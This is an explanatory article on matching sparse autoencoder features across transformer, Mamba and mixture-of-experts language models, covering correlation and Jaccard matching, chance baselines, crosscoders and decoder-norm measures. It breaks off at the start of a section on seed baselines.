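# Sparse autoencoder features compared across transformer, state-space and mixture-of-experts language models

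## What is being compared when features are matched across architectures?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into separate parts called features. In a language model, one feature might respond to Arabic script and another to the word "the" in mathematical prose. Most of this work has studied transformers, but a few groups have recently trained SAEs on other architectures and looked for features that also appear in transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to compare a transformer with Mamba, a recurrent model, and believed they were the first to do so. The meaning of a match between two features depends on what a feature is, where in each model it comes from, and how the two models work.

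### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

Each layer in a transformer reads the current vector, computes an output from it, and adds that output back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

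The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the fifth number in one model's residual stream to correspond to the fifth number in another's, even when both vectors are 768 numbers long, as they are in the two models that Wang and colleagues compared.

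### Why neurons are poor units of comparison

Some axes in a transformer are not arbitrary. The feed-forward layers between its attention steps apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, or neuron, separately. This distinguishes the neurons from all other directions and makes them the obvious thing to compare between models.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If two models represent the same concepts but combine them differently in their neurons, a neuron-by-neuron comparison will find little in common.

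The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to check, training one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored extra ones in directions that were not at right angles when each was rarely active.

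Superposition causes little interference only if features are seldom active together. Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readout along each neighbouring direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, a false signal. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero removes the false signals and leaves the true one at 0.69. Now suppose two features 144 degrees apart are both active with strength 1. Each reduces the other's readout to 0.19, which the subtraction removes. The inactive feature between them receives 0.31 from each, so it is the only one left after the subtraction.

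Comparing neurons across architectures is also difficult because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons. Wang and colleagues compared those neurons with the nearest equivalent units in Mamba and found almost no similarity. The two models could still share most of their concepts, so this result is weak evidence that their concepts differ.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

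If a model represents concepts as directions, and only a few are active on any token, it may be possible to find those directions by searching for a set that can rebuild every activation using only a few at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and point out that this is a known problem, sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a simple way to approach it.

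The SAE has one hidden layer, with more units than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features can be fully off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature adds when it fires. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

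$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activation, and the second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors, without reducing the number of active features.

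As a small invented example, take a residual stream with four dimensions and a dictionary of eight features. On the token "cell" in a biology article the activation is $x = (3.1,\ 5.2,\ 1.5,\ 1.0)$, and three features fire:

| Feature | Strength | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "cell" | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| biology text | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
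| singular noun | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1.0) |

With no decoder bias, the contributions add up to $\hat{x} = (3.0,\ 5.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$. The squared error is 0.02, the strengths sum to 8, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the loss is 0.10. The other five features stay off, even though they are not unrelated to $x$. Suppose a "legal text" feature has (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) as both its decoder vector and its encoder weights. Its raw score is 0.8 × 3.1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.38, which comes entirely from overlap with the other directions. A bias of −3.5 lowers the score to −0.12, and ReLU sets it to zero.

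The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking every strength, and many later SAEs drop it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep only the *k* largest strengths on each token, set the others to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 this way.

The resulting features reproduce the model's activations incompletely, and what counts as one feature depends on the size of the dictionary. Both are good reasons not to treat the features as the model's own components. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and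 digits) in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096, one of them specific to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

SAE features also partly reflect the training text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. They still found many features that fire on a single token, although they could make little sense of the others. A match between single-token features is therefore weaker evidence that two models have learned similar things than a match between more abstract features.

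### How the architectures process text

In each layer or pair of layers, every model discussed here brings in information from earlier tokens and processes each token's own vector. The architectures differ in how they do one or the other.

A **dense transformer** uses attention to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of their information. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately, using all of the layer's parameters every time. Attention requires the model to store information for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

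**Mamba**, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model. It carries the past forward in a state of fixed size, and it does both jobs in a single block. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the block starts from the residual stream $r_i$ at token $i$ and computes two projections of it, an input $x_i = W_{in} r_i$ and a gate $g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g r_i)$, where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A local convolution then blends the input with those of the few tokens just before it:

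$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv1D}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3}))$$

The result updates the state $h$:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication number by number. $F_a$ controls how much of the old state survives and $F_b$ what the current token adds. If an entry of $F_a$ stayed at 0.9, information in that slot would fade to about 35% of its strength after ten tokens; at 1 it would persist, and at 0 it would vanish at once. Because $F_a$ depends on $c_i$, the text itself determines which of these happens. Finally the block reads from the state, applies the gate and adds the result to the residual stream:

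$$s_i = h_i\,(W_c\, c_i) + W_d \circ c_i, \qquad r_i^{new} = r_i + W_o\,(s_i \circ g_i)$$

Information can therefore travel between tokens by two routes, the convolution for close neighbours and the state for everything further back.

**RWKV** is another recurrent design that replaces attention with running averages of earlier tokens, whose weights fade at learned rates. Like a transformer and unlike Mamba, it has a separate feed-forward step.

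A **mixture-of-experts (MoE) model** is a transformer with its attention left alone and its feed-forward layers changed. Such a layer holds many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token and activates only the top *k*. In the usual form the output is

$$\mathrm{MoE}(r) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \mathrm{top}\text{-}k} p_e(r)\, E_e(r)$$

where $E_e$ is an expert and $p_e$ the weight that the router gives it. With eight experts of equal size and *k* = 2, each token uses a quarter of the layer's expert parameters. This makes "the same size" ambiguous. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, matched their two models by the parameters active on each token, which leaves the MoE with more parameters in total.

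### Where an autoencoder can be attached

An SAE needs only vectors to train on, so researchers can train one almost anywhere in a model. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of feed-forward neurons, and mention the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of attention heads as alternatives. Most of these sites do not exist in every architecture.

| Site | Dense transformer | Mamba | RWKV | MoE |
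|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | after each layer | after each block | after each layer | after each layer |
| Feed-forward neurons | yes | no separate layer | yes | only in the experts chosen for the token |
| Output of the step that mixes tokens | attention output | state readout, before or after the gate | output of the recurrent step | attention output |
| Stored memory of the past | an entry for every token | fixed-size state | fixed-size state | an entry for every token |
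| Router scores | none | none | none | yes |

The residual stream is the only site that has much the same form in all four, and it carries everything a layer passes to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore trained 12 SAEs on the transformer, one after every layer, and 24 on Mamba, one after every block, each with 24,576 features. Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder on the output of the third of five layers in both of their models. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of features.

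Comparing features from the residual stream has two limitations. The stream starts as the token's own vector and layers only add to it, so part of what an SAE finds there may simply be the identity of the current token, which any language model must represent. In Mamba, the residual stream at a given token also lacks any information that is held in the state but not read out at that token, so an SAE trained on the stream can miss it.

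### Three meanings of universality

Olah and colleagues state the universality hypothesis as follows: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in four image-model architectures, including AlexNet and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal and presented the hypothesis as speculation. Researchers could catalogue features once and recognise them in other models if the hypothesis holds, but would have to study each important model from scratch if it mostly fails.

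For language models it helps to split the hypothesis into three claims, because evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

Matching features can mean finding the same concepts in both models, such as a feature for Arabic script. The natural test is whether the two features fire on the same tokens. This test doesn't require the models' axes to correspond, so it works for any two models that can process the same text. It can mislead, though, because features that represent different things can fire on many of the same inputs. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would fire on many of the same images.

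Two models have the same feature geometry if their features are arranged alike, so that concepts close together in one are also close together in the other. Each model's axes are arbitrary, so a direction in Mamba cannot be compared directly with one in a transformer. Researchers can instead compare the angles between features within each model, or test whether a single linear map takes all the feature directions in one model to their counterparts in the other. Two models can share concepts but differ in geometry. For example, both could have a feature for each month of the year, with the months arranged in a ring in one model and scattered in the other.

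The claim that two models share the same circuits concerns how they compute a feature and what they do with it afterwards. These can differ even between two transformers that differ only in their random initialization. Bricken and colleagues matched an Arabic-script feature between two such models and found that the firing patterns correlated at 0.91, but the features' effects on the predicted next token correlated at only 0.23. The lower figure probably overstates the difference, since both features raised the probability of Arabic tokens and most of the mismatch came from small, noise-like effects on unrelated tokens. Still, similar firing patterns are not enough to show that two models use a feature in the same way.

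The circuit claim has to be loosened somewhat before it can be tested across architectures, because Mamba has no attention heads to match with a transformer's. The two could still share an algorithm, with different components carrying out the same intermediate steps. Matching SAE features after each layer does not reveal those steps. To study them, Wang and colleagues instead replaced activations along chosen paths in Mamba and measured how its predictions changed.

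## How can a feature in one model be matched with a feature in another?

Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model each have a feature for Arabic script. The angle between the two features' decoder vectors can't be used to match them, because the models started from different random weights. Measuring the angle does work for a model and its fine-tuned copy. Researchers who compare architectures therefore match features by when they fire. Some train a separate dictionary on each model and pair up the features afterwards. Others train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

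### Why comparing decoder vectors fails

The usual measure of angle is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream might represent Arabic script along (1, 0) and base64 along (0, 1). Because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, rotating the whole model by a quarter turn gives a second model with the same outputs, but with Arabic along (0, 1) and base64 along (−1, 0). The two Arabic features have a cosine of 0, and the second model's Arabic feature has a cosine of 1 with the first model's base64 feature, so matching by angle would pair the wrong concepts.

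Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.04. If each model has its own arbitrary basis, two features from different models that represent the same concept should have a cosine in roughly this range. A cosine near zero is therefore no evidence that the concepts differ. A slightly higher cosine doesn't show that they agree either, since the best match among 24,576 random directions would reach about 0.15. If one residual stream has 512 dimensions and the other 768, the cosine can't be computed.

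Feature directions can generally be compared directly only between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and mostly keeps its axes. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the decoder vectors of nearly all shared features were closely aligned. But they also saw the direction of a feature drift substantially from layer to layer within one model. Their method counts features as the same if they fire on the same data, whatever their directions.

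Two independently trained models could share every concept and still have decoder vectors with cosines near zero. This basis problem affects the comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, who trained their dense and MoE models separately from scratch. Their first crosscoder classed many features as shared even though the two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles, and they concluded that this kind of crosscoder overestimates shared structure. They may well be right, but the cosines are poor evidence for it.

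Model stitching is one way around the problem. It trains a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then applies that map to the decoder vectors. The map is learned from pairs of activations that the two models computed on the same text, so this approach still depends on knowing which activations correspond, even though it ends up comparing directions.

### Pairing features that fire on the same tokens

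When the models have separate dictionaries, features can be matched by running both models on the same text. Each SAE turns its model's activations into feature strengths, giving every feature a list of numbers, one per token and mostly zeros. Two features match if their lists are similar.

The lists must line up, however. This is easy for the models that Wang and colleagues compared, Mamba-130M and an open transformer called Pythia-160M, because both use the same tokenizer. Other pairs of models split text differently. One might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbeliev" and "able", so the second token covers different letters in each. A simple remedy is to keep only the positions where tokens from both models end at the same character, here after "unbeliev" and after "able". That discards the position after "un", along with any feature that fires only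 on such fragments. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved this problem for models from different companies with a method they call semantic window expansion.

Once the lists line up, a study needs a score for their similarity. Wang and colleagues recorded every feature's strength on a million tokens of web text and used the Pearson correlation. For feature $i$ of model A, they took its highest correlation with any feature $j$ of model B, the max pairwise Pearson correlation or MPPC:

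$$\rho_i^{A \to B} = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i^A - \mu_i^A)(v_j^B - \mu_j^B)\right]}{\sigma_i^A\, \sigma_j^B}$$

Here $v_i^A$ is the feature's strength on a token, $\mu_i^A$ its average strength and $\sigma_i^A$ its standard deviation. The fraction is near 1 if the two features are strong on the same tokens and weak or inactive on the rest. It is 0 if their strengths have no linear relationship.

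Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, used ten million tokens of Wikipedia and a simpler score. They reduced every strength to on or off, counting anything above zero as on, and computed the Jaccard similarity. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, then

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

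They too kept the best match for each feature.

Suppose two features each fire on 10,000 tokens out of a million, a firing rate of 1%, and 8,000 of those tokens are the same. At least one of them fires on 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 tokens, so the Jaccard similarity is 8,000/12,000 ≈ 0.67. For the Pearson correlation, treat each feature as 1 when on and 0 when off. The features fire together on a fraction 0.008 of tokens, against 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for unrelated features, and each has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99:

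$$\frac{0.008 - 0.0001}{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.80$$

The same overlap gives 0.67 on one scale and 0.80 on the other, so a threshold chosen for one scale is not valid for the other.

The scores also diverge when features fire on the same tokens but with different strengths. If two features fire on the same four tokens in a long text, one with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other with 1, 2, 3 and 4, their Jaccard similarity is 1 but their correlation is only about 0.67. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens often with complex features, with two features responding to the same theme but each responding most strongly to different examples of it. Jaccard similarity ignores these differences, so it counts the faintest activation as much as the strongest. If an SAE leaves many features weakly active on irrelevant tokens, those tokens also count in full.

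Differences in firing rate lower both scores. Suppose one model has a feature for all base64 text that fires on 5% of tokens, and the other has a narrower one that fires on 1%, always inside base64. Even though the broad feature fires whenever the narrow one does, these rates limit the Jaccard similarity to 1/5 = 0.2 and the on/off correlation to 0.44. A low score may therefore mean that the two dictionaries split the same concepts into features differently, which is likely if one has many more features than the other. Nagaraj and colleagues matched a Mamba dictionary of 12,288 features against a transformer dictionary of 32,768, and they acknowledge that the difference in size is a confound.

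### How high a score can come from chance

If two unrelated features each fire on half of all tokens, they fire together on a quarter of tokens by chance, and at least one fires on three quarters. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33. Their Pearson correlation is 0 because, unlike Jaccard, its formula subtracts the overlap expected from the two firing rates.

The general case follows in one step. Let the firing rates be $p$ and $q$. Independent features fire together on a fraction $pq$ of tokens. At least one fires on $p + q - pq$, where the subtraction stops the overlap from counting twice. Hence

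$$J_{chance} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

For two features with the same firing rate this simplifies to $p/(2-p)$:

| Firing rate of both features | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.3 would be a real if modest match between sparse features, because the similarity expected by chance is negligible, but dense features could reach 0.3 by chance alone. SAEs are supposed to produce sparse features, but whether a particular SAE did so has to be checked, so interpreting a Jaccard score requires knowing the features' firing rates. Nagaraj and colleagues count any score above 0.35 as strong alignment, a threshold that two unrelated features would pass if each fired on 52% of tokens.

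Taking the best match pushes the score up further, especially in a larger dictionary, because adding candidates can raise the maximum but never lower it. For example, suppose a feature fires on ten tokens in a million, and we compare it with unrelated features that are equally rare. Each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a token with it. The best score among 100 candidates will almost certainly be zero, but among 589,824 candidates, about 59 will share a token by chance, and one shared token out of ten gives a correlation of 0.1.

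The effect is stronger for real features because they are not independent. Many of them follow common patterns in text, such as punctuation, line breaks or the starts of sentences, and so partially overlap with many others. Wang and colleagues actually searched 589,824 Mamba features, across all the blocks. When they ran the same search between two training runs of Pythia, which has half as many layers, each feature had half as many candidates. This gives the comparison with Mamba a small built-in advantage, though we can't tell from the candidate counts alone how much it matters.

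A study needs a null distribution, meaning the scores that the whole procedure produces when no features correspond. Nagaraj and colleagues admit that they had none. They based their thresholds on the range of scores they observed, and suggest that future work sample random pairs of features. Random pairs would be an improvement, but the resulting threshold would be too low because the score being tested is the highest of 32,768. A fairer null would shift one model's lists by several thousand tokens relative to the other's. Each feature would keep its firing rate and its tendency to fire in clusters, but would no longer line up with its counterpart. Repeating the full search on the shifted lists, including the step that takes the maximum, would show how much similarity comes from the search itself.

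A score well above this null shows only that the overlap is not a coincidence, and the two features may still represent different things. As a reference point for high scores, Wang and colleagues use a seed baseline, which is the scores between two models with the same architecture but different random seeds.

### One-way and mutual matches

Correlation and Jaccard similarity are the same in both directions, but the result of a best-match search depends on which model it starts from. Wang and colleagues start from each Pythia feature and look for its closest partner in Mamba, whereas Nagaraj and colleagues start from Mamba and look in Pythia. If every Pythia feature has a close match in Mamba, Mamba's dictionary covers Pythia's, but it could also contain thousands of features with no counterpart in Pythia. Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse search and report that it did not change their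 conclusion.

One-way matching also lets several features share a partner. Suppose model A has one base64 feature and model B has three narrower ones, which correlate with it at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Matching from B to A pairs all three with the same feature, so the concept appears three times in the results, while matching from A to B includes only the strongest of the three. A stricter rule accepts only mutual matches, in which each feature is the other's best match. It would keep the pair at 0.6 and leave B's other two base64 features unmatched, even though model A also represents base64.

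One-way matching suits studies of whether a concept is present at all in the other model, and mutual matching suits studies of whether two dictionaries divide up concepts in the same way. A reported percentage of matched features is hard to interpret without the matching rule, the direction of the search and the sizes of both dictionaries. Once features are paired, researchers can also compare the overall geometry of the two sets, using scores that ignore rotation.

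### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder removes the pairing step. Lindsey and colleagues designed it to follow features through the layers of one model and then applied it to pairs of models. For each token it takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of both models and computes a single set of strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^A x^A + W_{enc}^B x^B + b_{enc}\right)$$

Each feature has one strength but two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ for model A and $d_i^B$ for model B. The crosscoder uses them to rebuild each model's activation separately:

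$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^B$$

Since each decoder vector belongs to its own model's space, the two can point in unrelated directions or even have different numbers of dimensions. What makes them a single feature is that they share a strength on every token. Training makes this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

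The last term is the usual L1 penalty, weighted by the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths. Summing the lengths makes one shared feature add as much to the loss as two equivalent model-exclusive features. Suppose both models contain a concept, and reconstructing it takes a decoder vector of length 1 in each. At a strength of 1, one shared feature adds λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss, and two exclusive features, one for each model, also add 2λ. If the formula instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, the shared feature would add only √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ, so training would favor sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version "does not result in exclusive features".

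Many recent crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ activations with the largest values of $f_i(x)\,(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$ and 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 activations, of which a complicated token could use 150 and a simple one 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so a token's features no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

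### Sorting shared features from exclusive ones

If a feature helps to rebuild only model A, training should shrink its decoder vector for model B towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a number between 0 and 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken define it as the length in A divided by the sum of both lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

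Another version, which Chaudhari and colleagues use, has the larger of the two lengths in the denominator:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert - \lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right)$$

Both give 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths and 1 for a feature that exists only in A, but they differ in between:

| Length in A | Length in B | $R_i$ | $\Delta_i$ |
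|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cut-offs vary too. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature exclusive if $\Delta_i$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which means its shorter decoder vector is at most a fifth as long as the longer one. Chaudhari and colleagues use looser limits of 0.7 and 0.3, so a feature can count as exclusive to their dense model even if its decoder vector in the MoE is 60% as long. The two studies' counts of exclusive features are therefore not comparable.

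Decoder lengths also depend on the scale of the activations. If model B's activations are all twice as long as model A's, its decoder vectors will be longer too, and shared features will seem to belong more to B. Minder and colleagues saw a mild form of this even between a base model and its chat version. For independently trained models, it makes sense to bring the activations to a common scale first, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the layers of a single model.

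Lindsey and colleagues plotted the relative norms for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model and found three distinct groups. Of the million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were mostly shared. Later work found two faults in this sorting, with opposite effects.

### Too much sharing, and false exclusives

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive features were hard to interpret and fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in contexts with no apparent connection. They suggest that features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model where it is present. An exclusive feature then improves the loss by 3 and a shared one by 6. Training would include both if the dictionary had room for every feature, but it favors shared features when room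 is limited. An exclusive feature is then included only if it covers more cases, for instance by merging several concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 4,096 dictionary entries for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features fired at similar rates. With 1,024 entries for 700 true features, the exclusive ones fired more often. They believe real models always resemble the second, more crowded case, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold everything a model represents.

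Jiralerspong and Bricken found further signs of the bias. In their own synthetic data, every type of crosscoder they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. They also trained a standard crosscoder on two 8-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and practically no feature was fully exclusive. Even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had an average $R_i$ of 0.89, which means the Qwen decoder vector was about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

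To remedy this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside some features, about 10,000 out of 250,000, that must have the same decoder vector in both models and carry only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models share, leaving less of it for the others to represent. The features exclusive to one model then became sparser and mostly interpretable. But both tests compared closely related models. Requiring the same decoder vector assumes that the models share a basis, which independently trained models do not. Chaudhari and colleagues tried the remedy on independently trained models and found that the recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid the assumption with their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

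Minder and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a concept that both models represent looks exclusive to one of them. They found two ways this can happen in a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. In Complete Shrinkage, the concept is present but weak in one model, and the penalty shrinks its decoder vector there to zero. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept with an exclusive feature for one model and with different features for the other. The penalty allows this because it can be 2λ for either one shared feature or two exclusive ones. BatchTopK removes the tie because the shared feature uses one of the permitted activations, while the two exclusive ones use two.

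To detect false exclusives, they ask how well a feature of model A could help rebuild model B after all. Their method, Latent Scaling, searches for the multiple of the feature's decoder vector that best fits B's activations:

$$\beta_i^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^A - x^B \rVert^2$$

The same calculation for model A gives $\beta_i^A$. A ratio $\beta_i^B / \beta_i^A$ near 0 means that the feature is exclusive to A, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on B's reconstruction and on the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct distinguishes the two errors that can make a shared feature look exclusive. If the missing concept appears in the reconstruction, other features have taken it over; if it appears in the unreconstructed part, the penalty has shrunk it away.

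In Google's Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that appeared exclusive to the chat version. Most of them failed the test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. A causal experiment by Minder and colleagues supported this result. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, the relative norm did not identify the more important features.

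This is good evidence that BatchTopK makes the relative decoder norm more trustworthy for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, but weaker evidence for comparing a transformer with a Mamba. Latent Scaling places model A's decoder vector in model B's space, so the basis problem prevents it from being used unchanged on independently trained models. A version for different architectures would have to fit a new direction in model B for each feature. BatchTopK also doesn't enlarge the dictionary, so the competition that favours shared features remains. For both reasons, the number of shared features in a crosscoder depends partly on its size and training objective, and is not a direct count of what two models have in common.

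### What each method can miss

Separate dictionaries can fail to match a concept because the two SAEs happened to divide it differently. Features that rarely fire in the test text also leave too little data for a reliable match, and even a million tokens may contain few examples of something like an obscure chemical. The advantage of separate dictionaries is that each is trained without reference to the other model, so a match between them is an independent finding.

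A crosscoder computes each feature's strength by adding contributions from both models' activations, so a feature can fire because of model A alone. Suppose only model A represents sarcasm, but sarcastic passages contain more exclamation marks, which change model B's activations. Training would then give the "sarcasm" feature a decoder vector in B as well, and the feature would wrongly appear to be shared. Recomputing the feature's strengths from each model's activations separately would help expose such cases.

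Using a single strength for both models can also make a crosscoder split a concept they share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated concepts that are present in both models but often fire at different moments. The crosscoder represented concepts that seldom fired together as exclusive features, one in each model. They suggest this may be why their comparisons of real models repeatedly produced similar numbers of exclusive features in each model, many with similar meanings. If the same concept fires a token or two apart in two architectures, a crosscoder could produce the same false difference.

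The choice of layers affects both methods. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it is unclear which layers correspond when two models are very different. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by searching every layer. Nagaraj and colleagues and Jiralerspong and Bricken compare only the middle of each model, so a concept that one model computes early and the other late may look absent from one of them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training the crosscoder on several layers of each model, which takes more computation.

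Both methods miss whatever their dictionaries leave out, and Minder and colleagues measured how much this can matter for crosscoders. When they gave the Gemma base model all of the crosscoder's chat features, they closed 59% of the gap to the chat model over full responses. Using what the crosscoder left unexplained in the chat model instead closed slightly more, so a large part of the difference between the two models lay outside the dictionary.

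Finally, a model without a matching feature may still represent the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that had no match in Llama. They claim only that Llama has no single direction corresponding to the feature, and they stress that the model may still represent the idea. Llama could do so with several features together, or in a form that no linear method would find.

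## How much do features differ when the architecture stays the same?

If only 40% of a transformer's features had a match in Mamba, the architecture would not necessarily explain the other 60%. Two SAEs trained on the same transformer also learn some different features, because their training starts from different random weights. Comparing two transformers adds differences caused by randomness in the models' own training, and comparing models of different sizes or generations adds more. A difference can be attributed to architecture only if it is larger than these other sources would produce.

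### Two SAEs trained on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. Since both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, their decoder vectors can be compared by angle.

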